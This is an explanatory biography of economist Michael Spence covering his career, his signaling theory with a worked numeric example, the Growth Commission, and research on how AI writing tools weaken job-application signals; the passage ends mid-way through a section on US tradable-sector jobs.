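# Michael Spence: from signaling theory to writing on AI and growth

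## Who is Michael Spence, and where has he studied and worked?

A. Michael Spence (born 1943) is a Canadian-American economist who shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics with George Akerlof and Joseph Stiglitz for work on markets with asymmetric information, where one side of a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. He later studied economic growth, which in the long run depends heavily on productivity (output per hour worked). Because AI may raise productivity a lot, universities, journalists and companies now ask him about AI. He gave a guest lecture on the subject at an AI university in Abu Dhabi, according to MBZUAI's *Nobel Laureate Michael Spence on how AI is redefining the global economy* (2025). Khanna (2026), in *Now you see it, now you don’t*, reported his view that AI could transform the economy on a historic scale, leave little trace in the statistics, and still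 widen the gap in wealth.

### Education and teachers

Spence was born in New Jersey but grew up in Canada, where from 1955 he attended the University of Toronto Schools, a school attached to the university's College of Education. He left for Princeton in 1962, when, as he remembers it, liberal-arts education was uncommon in Canada. He earned a philosophy degree with highest honors in 1966, then went to Magdalen College, Oxford, on a Canadian Rhodes Scholarship, where he switched to mathematics and finished in 1968.

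Spence was an undergraduate at Princeton, though some biographies mistakenly say Yale. The Nobel Foundation makes this mistake in *A. Michael Spence*, its page of quick facts about him, and MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Michael Spence* lists a Yale B.A. from 1966. But in *A. Michael Spence*, the autobiography he wrote for the Nobel Foundation after winning the prize, Spence names Princeton, thanks three of his teachers there and mentions playing ice hockey for the university for four years. His faculty page, Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A. Michael Spence*, also lists Princeton, and Palmore quoted his Princeton hockey coach in *Five Years Of Spence*, a profile for Harvard's student newspaper.

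Spence began a PhD in economics at Harvard in the fall of 1968. Two years later he was rapporteur for a faculty seminar at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, which meant writing up its discussions. The seminar's members included his three thesis advisers, Kenneth Arrow, Thomas Schelling and Richard Zeckhauser. In his autobiography, he describes in some detail what he got from each.

Arrow taught Spence mathematical economics and general equilibrium theory, the study of how prices in all of an economy's markets are determined together. When Spence's take-home exam for the course went missing, he found a copy, rushed it to Arrow and watched him go through its twelve pages at about two seconds a page. Arrow then started asking about the assumptions on page five, although Spence had assumed he wasn't really reading.

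Schelling's lesson was more a way of looking at things. He reasoned by analogy, choosing analogies with just the right similarities to the problem and just the right differences. He and Spence spent hours on topics such as military deterrence, tipping points, and how surfers and swimmers sort themselves out on a crowded beach. Spence traces much of his curiosity to these sessions. He writes that many of his younger colleagues came to economics with policy questions, whereas he mostly wanted to know how markets and things like markets worked.

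Zeckhauser kept Spence from leaving academic life and got him started in teaching. Together they wrote Spence's first paper, which covered two problems in insurance: moral hazard (people may take less care once they are insured) and adverse selection (the people most eager to buy insurance tend to be the riskiest to insure). Both are problems for insurers because they cannot see everything their customers know or do. More than once, Zeckhauser told Spence the answer to a complicated market problem, and Spence did not fully understand it. He then spent a couple of weeks building a model and found that Zeckhauser had been right.

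Spence wrote his doctoral thesis, *Market Signaling*, on how people can credibly reveal what others cannot observe about them. He says he never got the usual advice to pick a safe topic, or didn't hear it if he did. The thesis earned him his doctorate in 1972 and Harvard's David A. Wells Prize for the year's outstanding dissertation, and it became the core of the work for which he later shared the Nobel Prize.

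### Professor at Stanford and Harvard

Spence went to Stanford in 1973 as an associate professor of economics. Two colleagues there, Jim Rosse and Bruce Owen, helped him connect his theoretical work to industrial organization, the study of how firms compete within an industry. He returned to Harvard as a professor in 1975 and later held a joint appointment in the economics department and the business school.

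Schelling had a hand in the hiring. Many in the economics department were reluctant to give tenure to someone whose work they didn't know, he told Palmore, so he handed out some twenty copies of Spence's book and asked them to read it over the weekend. By Tuesday they were "wildly enthusiastic." (The story as printed has this happening in 1976, with Spence still at Stanford. Since Spence and Stanford both have him back at Harvard in 1975, the date in the story is probably a year late.)

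Spence taught graduate economic theory at Harvard and used business-school strategy cases to teach industrial organization to undergraduates. Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer took the graduate theory course as undergraduates in 1976, and by his account both got A's. Harvard gave him its John Kenneth Galbraith Prize for teaching, and the American Economic Association gave him the John Bates Clark Medal, which it then awarded every two years to an economist under 40.

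Biographies give different years for the medal. Spence's own timeline has 1982, while Stanford Graduate School of Business and New York University's business school, NYU Stern, both have 1981. The better date is 1981. Spence compiled the timeline about twenty years later, and it also dates the Galbraith Prize to 1979, whereas Stanford has 1978, so he may well have been a year off on both.

### Dean at Harvard, 1984–1990

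Spence became chairman of Harvard's economics department in 1983. Within months, Harvard's president, Derek Bok, chose him as dean of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, a post many at Harvard considered the second most powerful in the university. Spence became dean in July 1984, when he was 40 and his only administrative experience was his short time as chairman. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Spence Introduced as Dean*, there were reports that Bok had first offered the job to someone else, but Bok declined to comment on them.

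The dean ran Harvard College, the Graduate School of Arts and Sciences and the university's continuing-education division. According to Abramowitz's *Spence Will Join Select Company*, they had about 6,500 undergraduates, 2,000 graduate students and nearly 800 professors, with resources equal to those of Harvard's eight other faculties combined. The dean oversaw budget, curriculum and tenure. Schelling thought an economist like Spence would want the job because he had studied organizations and now wished to try running one.

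Getz reports in *So Far, So Good* that Spence had three priorities six months into the job. He had appointed a committee to review the graduate school, where little had changed since the last review in 1969. He had asked every department to report on its junior faculty, only 15 percent of whom got tenure at Harvard. He was also putting small computers into the departments, the only one of the three efforts that had produced anything concrete by then. He planned to meet each of the 300-odd tenured faculty members in person.

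Spence's deanship came to center on the junior-faculty problem. He studied the demographic and economic trends that would shape academic hiring over the coming decades, and concluded that Harvard could stay competitive only if it promoted more of its own people. He quietly abolished one obstacle to this, the Graustein system, a rigid formula that had for decades determined how many senior appointments a department could make and when.

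After Spence had been dean for five years, Palmore found that his supporters and critics agreed that little had visibly changed. Supporters thought he was working on fundamentals, while critics saw one committee after another. The historian Steven Ozment, who had served under him as an associate dean, warned that prudence can turn into dawdling, and the economist Hendrik Houthakker complained that the dean's office had grown too large. Spence himself estimated that the tenure reform would need about another five years before anyone noticed its effects. He left before then, so it is hard to credit or blame him for the reform.

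In March 1990 Spence announced that he was leaving Harvard to run Stanford's business school. Walkowitz reported in *Spence Resigns to Take Stanford Post* that academics considered the move a significant step down, from a faculty of more than 700 to one of about 80 full-time members. Spence gave family reasons. James Rosse, Stanford's provost and the head of its search committee, had helped Spence with industrial organization in the 1970s. Rosse said that people at Stanford knew Spence was restless, a word Spence disputed. Harvard was also about to begin a multibillion-dollar fundraising drive in which the dean would play a central part, and the sociologist David Riesman doubted that Spence enjoyed asking for money.

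Walkowitz credited Spence with overhauling the faculty's accounts, which had been disorganized when he arrived. But Harvard Magazine's *A Dean for All Weathers* (2002) put the annual operating deficit he left behind at some $12 million, nearly 5 percent of the budget (which implies a total budget of around $250 million). It also described dozens of unfilled needs for new professors and freshman dormitories in bad repair. Both accounts can be true, since a dean can put the books in order without balancing them. The article was also a tribute to Jeremy Knowles, the dean who later closed the deficit, and such a tribute is more effective if it begins with serious problems. Still, the deficit was real, and a year of strict economies under an acting dean only reduced it to nearly $10 million.

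### Dean at Stanford's business school, 1990–1999

At Stanford, Spence was responsible for the finances, organization and educational policies of a single professional school. He expected to have little time for research there either, but the school's subjects were close to his own, and he thought he would take more part in its intellectual life than a dean could at Harvard.

The school's own history, Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Dean Michael Spence*, credits his nine years as dean with a Global Management Program, a Center for Entrepreneurial Studies, a $31 million residence for students and visiting executives, and a dozen new courses for executives. Applications to the MBA program rose to roughly 7,000 for 360 places. A school's account of its former dean is bound to be friendly. Demand for MBAs also depends on many things besides the dean, so the residence and programs are easier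 to attribute to him than the rise in applications.

In Stanford Magazine's *A Tale of Two Deans* (1999), Spence chose the global management program as his biggest accomplishment. His largest fundraising campaign had brought in $90 million, which is somewhat at odds with Riesman's doubts. He thought his most serious mistake was not investing enough in computers early enough. This is surprising, because he had made computers a priority at Harvard in 1984 and told Stanford's Faculty Senate in 1998 that information technology had had an immense impact on businesses and markets.

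From 1991 to 1997 he also held a public role closer to his later interests, as chair of the National Research Council's Board on Science, Technology, and Economic Policy, which advised on how research and technology affect the American economy. In a 1994 report, the council called for changes in economic policy to bring about longer-term growth in productivity, employment and living standards.

### Business, Hoover and New York

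When he stepped down in 1999, Spence told Stanford Magazine that he would teach an experimental class on electronic commerce and "dabble in the business world." He became a partner at Oak Hill Capital Partners, an investment firm in Menlo Park. He taught the new course in early 2000 with Garth Saloner, an economist he had recruited to the business school, and the two prepared fourteen case studies for it on subjects such as auctions, pricing and logistics. Stanford Business School (2000) announced that he would take up a different endowed chair that September, but Stanford Graduate School of Business counts him as emeritus from 2000, so he held the new chair only briefly, if at all.

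Spence began serving on company boards in 1986, when he joined Polaroid's while he was dean at Harvard. In 1995 he joined the board of Siebel Systems, then a new software company. He was also a director of General Mills, Nike, Bank of America and Sun Microsystems. By 2010 he was on the boards of Genpact, an outsourcing company, and MercadoLibre, the Latin American online marketplace.

The Hoover Institution, a public-policy research center at Stanford, made Spence a senior fellow after he won the Nobel. He was the fifth laureate among its fellows at the time. The announcement is undated, but the Hoover Institution (2004) reported the news in its spring newsletter, so he was appointed in late 2003 or early 2004. From 2006 to 2010 he chaired the Commission on Growth and Development, an independent group that studied how poor countries can grow quickly.

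In February 2010, the student newspaper at Stanford, nicknamed the Farm, reported that Spence would leave for NYU (McFadden (2010), *Nobel laureate Spence to leave Farm for NYU*). He became professor of economics at NYU Stern on September 1, while remaining a Hoover fellow and a Stanford emeritus professor. By then he was also a consultant to PIMCO, the bond-investment company, and an adviser to Oak Hill's investment-management arm. A year later, he began teaching MBA students in Milan about growth in emerging economies while keeping his New York job, according to BusinessBecause's *Nobel Economist Michael Spence Joins SDA Bocconi Faculty*.

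### The posts he holds now

Spence has almost certainly left NYU, although online biographies from the Hoover Institution and the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy call him a professor at NYU Stern. Hoover's gives a book from 2011 as his latest publication, and MIT's contains the Yale mistake. Four other biographies mention *Permacrisis*, the book he published in 2023 with Mohamed El-Erian, Gordon Brown and Reid Lidow, so they cannot be very old. They are the Council on Foreign Relations' *A. Michael Spence*, Magdalen College, Oxford's *Professor Michael Spence*, Project Syndicate's *Michael Spence* and Harry Walker Agency's *Michael Spence*. None of the four lists a post at NYU or gives a date for his departure.

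Spence is professor emeritus at Stanford, a senior fellow at Hoover, a distinguished visiting fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (an American foreign-policy institute), an honorary fellow of his old Oxford college and a distinguished academic visitor at Queens' College, Cambridge. He also teaches at Bocconi University in Milan, where the Council and Google both list him as senior professor. Other biographies list him as "adjunct" professor, and the Council's page also uses "clinical" further down.

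Spence is a senior adviser to two investment firms, Jasper Ridge Partners and General Atlantic, and chairs General Atlantic's Global Growth Institute. He also sits on the advisory council of the Luohan Academy, a research institute in Hangzhou, China.

Spence's newest role is as an academic adviser to Google's research on AI and the economy. Google introduced him, El-Erian and the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle as advisers at a forum in Washington on April 14, 2026. The date comes from the co-host's copy of the announcement, MIT FutureTech's *Bringing people together at AI for the Economy Forum* (2026). In *AI & Economy Research Program*, Google describes its advisers as independent and seeks their views on productivity, the workforce and new models of growth. Spence also writes about these subjects in public, so his role advising a company that sells AI is relevant to readers of that work.

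## What did his signaling theory show, and why did it win a Nobel Prize?

Employers usually cannot tell how good an applicant will be before hiring them. Finding out may take months, and by then the employer has paid for training and signed a contract, so Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, compared hiring someone to buying a lottery ticket. Asking applicants how good they are doesn't help much, because weak applicants have an incentive to say they are strong. In his Nobel lecture, *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets*, Spence (2001) pointed out that signals are not very complicated when both sides want accurate information to get across. But their interests usually diverge in markets where quality is hard to see.

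An employer who cannot tell applicants apart can offer everyone a wage equal to the average worker's output. Strong workers then earn less than they produce, so some may leave to work for themselves. Their departure lowers average output, and the wage with it, until perhaps only weak workers remain. This is a form of adverse selection, a problem insurers also face. Strong applicants may be able to avoid it by signaling, which means doing something that weak applicants would not find worth copying.

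### The 1973 model

Spence's article outlined the theory from his doctoral thesis, and he published the fuller version in 1974 as a book, *Market Signaling*. He divided the things an employer can see about an applicant into signals, such as education, which the applicant can change at some cost, and indices, such as age and sex, which the applicant cannot change.

In the model, employers start with beliefs about how much people with each level of education produce, and they set wages to match. Applicants look at the wages and choose the level of education that leaves them with the most after its costs, which include time and effort as well as money. Employers then hire, learn what the new workers produce, and revise their beliefs before the next group arrives. The market is in equilibrium when workers produce what employers expected, so employers have no reason to change their beliefs.

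In the basic version, education adds nothing to output. This is unrealistic, but it means that any reward for education must come from what it reveals about the worker. Spence also made an assumption he called critical, that education is less of a burden for able workers, for instance because they find studying easier. If the burden were the same for everyone, everyone would respond to the same wages in the same way, and employers would learn nothing from a worker's education.

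### A worked example

Suppose workers in group I each produce 1, and workers in group II each produce 2. An amount *y* of education costs a group I worker *y* and a group II worker *y*/2. Employers believe that anyone with at least *y\** of education belongs to group II, so they pay those people 2 and everyone else 1.

Nobody will choose an amount between zero and *y\**, since it would cost something without raising the wage. Going beyond *y\** is pointless for the same reason. Each worker therefore compares two options:

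- A group I worker gets 1 without education and 2 − *y\** with it. He stays uneducated if 1 > 2 − *y\**, which means *y\** > 1.
- A group II worker gets 1 without education and 2 − *y\**/2 with it. She becomes educated if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, which means *y\** < 2.

The employers' beliefs therefore come true whenever 1 < *y\** < 2. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, in which the two types choose different signals, so the signal reveals the type.

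If the groups are equal in size and *y\** is 1.5, group I workers earn 1, while group II workers earn 2, spend 0.75 on education and keep 1.25. Without the signal, employers would pay everyone the average, 1.5, and both groups would be better off. But a group II worker who skipped the education on her own would earn only 1.

| Equal groups | Group I keeps | Group II keeps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
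| No signal | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| *y\** just above 1 | 1 | just under 1.5 | just under 1.25 |
| *y\** = 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| *y\** just below 2 | 1 | just over 1 | just over 1 |

Output is 1.5 per worker in every case, and only spending on education changes. At *y\** = 1.5, each group I worker earns 0.5 less than the average wage, while each group II worker earns 0.5 more but spends 0.75 on education to get it. Education is worthwhile for the individual even though it yields nothing for society. Raising *y\** increases the spending without improving the sorting, which is already perfect.

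Signaling can make group II better off. If four workers in five belong to group I, the average wage is only 1.2, and group II does better with the signal, at 1.25. Signaling can also keep these stronger workers from leaving. Suppose they could make 1.3 working for themselves. They would turn down a wage of 1.2, but with *y\** at 1.1 they would stay and keep 1.45, while group I would earn 1 either way. When the groups are equal in size, signaling can't make group II better off, because it never leaves them with more than the average wage of 1.5.

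### Why there are many equilibria

Any *y\** between 1 and 2 confirms the employers' beliefs, so the model does not determine how much education strong workers will get. There are also pooling equilibria, in which everyone gets the same education and is paid the average productivity. If the two groups are the same size, employers might pay 1.5 to people without education and require more than 1 unit before paying 2. Nobody would then get any education, and employers would never see evidence against their beliefs. Or they might pay 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units and 1 to everyone else. Everyone would then get 0.4 units, so a job requirement that conveys no information could last indefinitely.

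Spence used this to show how unequal treatment can persist without prejudice. Suppose men and women have the same abilities and the same education costs, but employers judge men by the record of past male hires and women by that of past female hires. The education bar for higher pay could settle at 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women. After education costs, high-ability men would keep 1.45 and equally able women 1.05, and employers' experience would keep confirming both bars.

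Later economists looked for reasons to expect one particular equilibrium. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the prize committee's account of the laureates' work, John Riley showed in 1975 that only the separating equilibrium with the least education survives when employers experiment with wages. Suppose the bar is 1.5 and one employer offers 1.9 to people with 1.2 units. Group II workers would accept, because they would keep 1.3 instead of 1.25. Group I workers would keep only 0.7, so they would decline. The employer would make 0.1 on each hire, so others would copy the offer, and competition would push the bar down toward 1.

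In-Koo Cho and David Kreps (1987) reached a similar result by restricting what employers may reasonably believe. A group I worker could never gain by getting 1.2 units, even if it earned him a wage of 2. An employer who meets someone with 1.2 units should therefore conclude that she belongs to group II, so she doesn't need 1.5. The same reasoning rules out the pooling equilibria, including the one without education. In the equilibrium that survives, group II gets only as much education as it needs to distinguish itself from group I. If the groups are the same size, this still leaves group I worse off than no signaling would, and group II no better off.

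### Does school reveal skill or build it?

The main objection to the model is that people learn useful things at school. In the older human-capital theory, education is an investment, and graduates earn more because it has made them more productive. Spence's *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (1981) showed that the two explanations are hard to tell apart because in both, educated people produce more and earn more. To separate them, an economist would have to know what group I would produce with schooling and what group II would produce without it, but cannot observe either in the market.

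Even sending people to college at random would not show which theory is right, since both predict that those people would earn more. Handing out diplomas at random would test signaling more cleanly, as Autor explains in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, his lecture notes for an MIT course. He describes a study by Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000) that came close to this by using the GED, an exam that lets Americans who dropped out of high school earn an equivalent certificate. States set different passing marks, so some scores that earned a certificate in Texas did not earn one in New York.

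Tyler and his colleagues compared the later earnings of people with the same scores on either side of this divide. They also compared higher scorers, who passed in both groups of states, to remove any general difference in pay between the states. Among white test-takers, the certificate raised earnings by about 20 percent after five years. Since their scores were the same, the most likely reason is what employers inferred from the certificate. But nobody in the comparison received extra schooling, so the study doesn't measure how much people learn in school. The average candidate also studied for only about 20 hours, so the GED is a poor guide to the value of a four-year degree.

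The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also cites two studies of high-school enrollment and dropout rates, by Lang and Kropp (1986) and Bedard (2001), whose data fit a signaling model and conflict with a pure human-capital model. This is evidence that signaling plays some part, but school could still teach students a great deal.

Spence argued that education could pay off for individuals even if it taught them nothing, so graduates' higher wages do not prove that school made them more productive. He never claimed that schools teach nothing. He also accepted in 1973 that signals can benefit society when they help put the right people in the right jobs. Whether that benefit justifies their cost depends on what other ways of sorting people are available.

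His 1981 paper modeled education as both building skills and signaling ability. People on average still tended to get too much education. But very able people whose schooling costs were high, perhaps because their families were poor, could get far too little, because employers could not see their ability and judged them by their schooling.

### The 2001 prize

The prize committee credited each of the three laureates with a different part of the theory. Akerlof had explained the problem in a 1970 article on used cars. Buyers who cannot recognize a bad car will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars refuse to sell and bad cars come to dominate the market. Spence showed that the better-informed side can respond by taking a costly action that reveals its quality. Stiglitz showed how the less-informed side can draw out the information it lacks. An insurer, for example, can offer one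 policy with full coverage and a cheaper one with a deductible (the part of a loss that customers pay themselves). High-risk customers choose full coverage and low-risk customers accept the deductible, so their choices reveal their risk. Stiglitz did this work with Michael Rothschild, and their distinction between separating and pooling equilibria became standard.

Sociologists had already informally discussed education as a credential. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credited Spence with developing and formalizing the idea and working out its consequences, which made it possible to apply the idea elsewhere. One application concerns dividends, which many countries tax more heavily than capital gains. A company with good prospects may pay them anyway, because a company with poor prospects could not afford to. Other economists used similar reasoning to explain why makers of good products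 spend heavily on advertising.

The committee also praised Spence's work on industrial organization, though the prize was not for that. In 1976 he published a model of monopolistic competition, in which many firms sell similar but not identical products. His work on this subject influenced theories of trade and growth. In 1977 he published a model of how established firms' investment in capacity affects whether new firms enter a market.

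### AI-written applications

In an October 2025 interview with MBZUAI, Spence applied these ideas to AI. He noted that it is hard to know whether a person or an AI produced a text unless the writer says so. Language models also remove the language mistakes that used to expose fraudsters. Job applications raise the same problem. Writing a letter for a particular job takes time, so such a letter used to suggest that the applicant was able and interested.

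Making letters easier to write would not necessarily destroy this signal. In the worked example, halving the cost of education for both groups would only move the bar to between 2 and 4 units, and group II would spend as much as before. But there is a limit to how closely a letter can be tailored to a job. Once AI lets everyone reach that limit with almost no effort, strong applicants can't stand out by tailoring their letters further.

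In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied this on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short jobs. They collected data on about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, and had a language model score how well applications were tailored to the job descriptions. Before ChatGPT's release, making an application one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Tailoring also reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After AI writing tools spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the people they hired would finish.

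Galdin and Silbert then used the earlier data to simulate the same market without written signals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Wages fell by 5 percent, but the total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1 percent, partly because workers no longer spent time writing applications. The before-and-after comparison is the better test of Spence's theory, since the simulation assumes that able workers can signal more easily.

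Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when the same website introduced its own AI letter-writing tool in April 2023. They examined 5.8 million applications for 114,244 jobs over eight months. The link between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52 percent, beginning in the first month. It also weakened for letters written without the tool, as one would expect if employers cannot tell which letters were written with it. Experienced employers reacted more strongly, which fits Spence's theory that employers revise their beliefs as they hire.

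Cui and her colleagues found no evidence that overall hiring or wages changed. This does not contradict the simulation, which removed written signals completely, because applicants used the new tool for only about 17 percent of applications. Total hiring can also stay the same while different people get the jobs.

Employers began to rely more on workers' reputations on the site, and the link between reputation and hearing back rose by 22 percent. A record of past jobs is harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers have no past jobs to show. Reputation may also be a poor substitute for letters, since Galdin and Silbert estimated that it and other visible characteristics explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability.

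Spence told MBZUAI that companies and governments would look for signals of trustworthiness that are hard to imitate, such as reliable ways to check what people read or hear. He also wanted regulation that makes misleading information more expensive to deliver, as financial disclosure laws do. Both proposals are meant to restore the cost difference his 1973 model depends on.

He was also concerned that AI used to screen job applicants could be biased and could reject unusual people who might have stood out in a more personal process. Able people with little schooling face a similar risk in his 1981 model, since their strengths do not appear in the record an employer sees.

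## How did he come to lead a commission on economic growth, and what did it find?

Spence's signaling model dealt with what buyers and sellers know about each other. He later asked how cheaper information changes a market's reach. In a 2004 lecture in Hong Kong, he argued that the internet lowers the cost of forming and running markets (abstract, CUHK, *Economic Growth, the Internet and the Evolving Structure of Global Markets*). Markets can then cover a wider area, and workers in different countries begin to compete. If a company in Chicago can hire bookkeepers in Bangalore, for example, bookkeepers' pay will tend to rise in Bangalore and fall in Chicago. Spence thought the potential for such changes was already dramatically influencing the world economy.

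### An outsider takes the chair

Spence had never specialized in developing countries, and he told the podcast host Barry Ritholtz (2019), in *Transcript*, that he "stumbled into" the subject. In the early 2000s, World Bank staff invited him to lecture on investment and growth at a spring conference. He asked why they wanted him, then accepted to test himself. If the lecture was a disaster, he would know to leave development to the thousands of people already expert in it. He called this a screening device, an economist's term for a test that reveals hidden information. The lecture seemed to go all right, and the commission grew out of it.

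Around the end of 2005, senior World Bank staff asked Spence to lead a commission on growth, according to a June 2008 article by the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik, reprinted in Macmillan's *Is There a New Washington Consensus?* Rodrik writes that Spence doubted he was the right person, since he had mostly done theoretical work on advanced economies and had run a business school. But the question intrigued him, and the people he hoped to recruit were enthusiastic.

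By then, the Washington Consensus had lost much of its authority. The economist John Williamson had drawn up this list of policies for developing countries about 15 years earlier. Spence told Ritholtz that the list was sensible and that its critics had been unfair. He thought the problem was that some governments, especially in Latin America, had reduced it to little more than privatizing and liberalizing. Meanwhile, China, India and others had built up a lot of experience that nobody had yet summarized for policymakers.

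The Commission on Growth and Development, or Growth Commission, started work in April 2006. Nineteen of its 21 members were leaders from government and business, mostly from developing countries. The other two were Spence and Robert Solow, who had won a Nobel Prize for his theory of growth. The World Bank, the Hewlett Foundation and the governments of Australia, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain supported the commission.

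The members spent two years listening to academics and officials and comparing what they heard with their own experience of government, but did no original research. *Trust the Development Experts* (Easterly, 2008) lists 300 academic experts, 12 workshops, 13 consultations and a budget of $4 million. The commission published its findings in May 2008 for the leaders of developing countries and the officials who advise them.

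### Thirteen fast-growing economies

The Commission on Growth and Development's *The Growth Report* starts from 13 economies that had grown by an average of at least 7 percent a year for 25 years or longer since the Second World War. Nine were in East and Southeast Asia: Japan, South Korea, China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. The other four were Brazil, Botswana, Oman and Malta. An economy that grows by 7 percent a year is 1.07 times as large after one year and 1.07¹⁰, or 1.97, times as large after ten, so it nearly doubles in a decade. After 25 years it is 5.4 times as large. (Income per person rises more slowly if the population is growing too.)

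Advanced countries rarely grow faster than 3 percent a year. Spence attributes the 13 economies' faster growth to catching up. In Solow's theory, long-run growth depends on new technology, and a rich country has to wait for someone to invent it. A poor country can import and adapt existing technology, often with help from foreign companies that build factories there.

A growing economy also needs customers. Where the average income is $500 a year, people buy food, shelter, energy and little else, so a factory that sells only at home soon runs out of buyers. Exporters can expand without pushing down their prices because the world market is so large. Even China was small next to it in the early years of its growth. In an interview that the Hoover Institution reprinted in part, Spence said the importance of the global economy had surprised him.

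The commission found that the 13 had five things in common:

- They made full use of the world economy, both for knowledge and for customers.
- They kept inflation modest and public finances sustainable.
- They saved and invested heavily. The commission suggested that public and private investment together should come to at least 25 percent of GDP.
- They let prices guide where labor and capital went, including the movement of workers from farms to factories.
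- They had capable governments that were committed to growth.

Spence came to see the last of these as especially important. According to Blattman's *Recommended listening*, which summarizes a later interview, Spence had expected development to be mainly about solving complicated economic problems but came away thinking it was mainly about government.

### Ingredients without a recipe

The commission declined to turn the five features into a program. Solow compared them to a list of ingredients, which is not enough to make a dish. How much of each is needed, and in what order, depends on the country and the time, so the commission left those decisions to teams of economists and policymakers, each working on a single economy for years.

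The commission thought opening a country to foreign capital could help in the long run, but only once its economy was diversified, its capital markets were mature and its financial institutions were strong. Until then, it saw a case for keeping capital controls, even if some money got around them. It also accepted that governments could promote particular industries, as long as the support was temporary and they judged the results critically. Poor countries often lack institutions that markets elsewhere rely on, and nobody can be sure how a market will work without them. The commission therefore advised governments to move in small steps and correct their mistakes as they went.

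### Criticisms of the report

The Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), pointed out in *Everything old is new again* that the commission had studied only successes. This is a serious weakness, because even if all thirteen fast-growing economies in the sample invested heavily, many countries that stagnated may have done so too.

Spence's account of China provides a little of the missing comparison. He told Ritholtz that for 29 years after the 1949 revolution, the government invested heavily in the economy and education with little result. Growth took off only after 1978, when the government opened the economy and began to use markets. This suggests that investment alone was not enough, although other things in China also changed after 1978.

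The IMF economists Berg, Ostry and Zettelmeyer used a better method, asking why some periods of growth last longer than others. They found that growth lasted longer in countries that exported more and had stable economies, which supports two of the commission's five features. It also lasted longer where incomes were more equal and institutions were democratic.

The commission conceded that it did not know which conditions were sufficient for growth, and could not say for sure that its recommendations were necessary. Spence was more confident in the commission's launch announcement, *Commission Identifies Policy Ingredients for Successful Growth* (2008), where he said that such growth "can be explained and repeated." A sample of 13 successes does not support the claim that it can be repeated.

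The Bretton Woods Project also accused the commission of a "growth fetish" for equating good growth with rising GDP. The commission did treat growth as a means of escaping poverty, and it called for equal opportunity, better child nutrition and protection for people hurt by economic change. But it chose its 13 model countries by GDP alone, so a country growing by 5 percent a year could not have made the list even if it had done more for health or equality.

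William Easterly, an economist at New York University, criticized the commission's whole approach. He summarized its answer as "we do not know, but trust experts to figure it out." He asked what an expert could have learned from other cases if every country and every moment is different. He also thought the praise for capable leaders was circular, because people tend to judge leaders great after seeing high growth. Growth also comes and goes, he argued, and only two of the 13 episodes were still under way when the commission studied them. Easterly preferred to rely on economic and political freedom, which lets millions of people try out their own ideas. As evidence, he said that freer places are richer in the long run, as South Korea is compared with North Korea.

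Easterly's point about leaders is hard to answer unless someone rates governments before their economic results are known. His point about growth ending is weaker. Japan's boom ended partly because it had succeeded in catching up with richer countries. Brazil fits his argument much better, because it stalled while it was still far behind. South Korea is also an awkward example for him, since much of its fast growth came under authoritarian governments.

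Rodrik agreed with Easterly that the commission had given up on universal recipes, but he considered this progress. Advisers used to arrive with a fixed idea of what was wrong and a long list of reforms to carry out at once. He wanted them to look for the few obstacles holding a particular economy back, try a limited remedy and check whether it worked. Experts can know how to find those obstacles even if every country is different. Rodrik did not think the report was brilliant. He wrote that it had no big ideas of its own and that the commission sometimes tried too hard to please everyone.

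### From the commission to *The Next Convergence*

Spence based his book *The Next Convergence* (2011) on the commission's findings and put the 13 economies into a longer history. Between 1750 and 1950, growth of only 1.5 to 1.9 percent a year raised average incomes in the industrializing countries 20- to 40-fold, but it reached only about 15 percent of the world's people. Spence argued that colonial rule and a fairly closed world economy had held back the other 85 percent. After 1945 both obstacles weakened, and poorer countries began to catch up, a process he expected to last about a century. He thought another 60 percent of humanity would have joined the affluent by 2045.

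Spence has since become a little more cautious. In 2014 he gave a lecture called *Has Growth and Convergence of Developing Economies Been Derailed?*, and in 2019 he told Ritholtz that he might have been "a bit optimistic." But he still thought the process would be very hard to stop. China looked likely to become a high-income country within 10 to 15 years, with India further behind.

### What happened to American jobs

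If billions of people are joining the world economy, workers in rich countries will face new competition. In *The Evolving Structure of the American Economy and the Employment Challenge* (2011), Spence and Sandile Hlatshwayo, a researcher at NYU's business school, looked for the effects of that competition in the United States between 1990 and 2008.

Spence and Hlatshwayo divided the economy into a tradable sector, whose output can be produced in one country and used in another, and a non-tradable sector, whose output cannot. They borrowed a method from the economists Bradford Jensen and Lori Kletzer, who classified industries by where in the country they operate. Shops and dry cleaners are everywhere because they have to be near their customers, so they are non-tradable. Mines are concentrated in a few places and sell to the rest, so mining is tradable. Spence and Hlatshwayo then adjusted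 the results using import and export data and common sense, and split some industries between the two sectors.

For each sector, they counted jobs and measured value added, which is a business's sales minus what it buys from other businesses. Value added per job tends to track workers' incomes. The table shows value added per job in 2005 dollars, from a later revision of the study.

| | Tradable | Non-tradable |
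|---|---|---|
| Jobs added, 1990–2008 | about 0.6 million | 26.7 million |
| Value added per job, 1990 | just under $80,000 | about $70,000 |
| Value added per job, 2008 | $121,000 | $80,000 |
| Increase per job | 54.9% | 13.9% |

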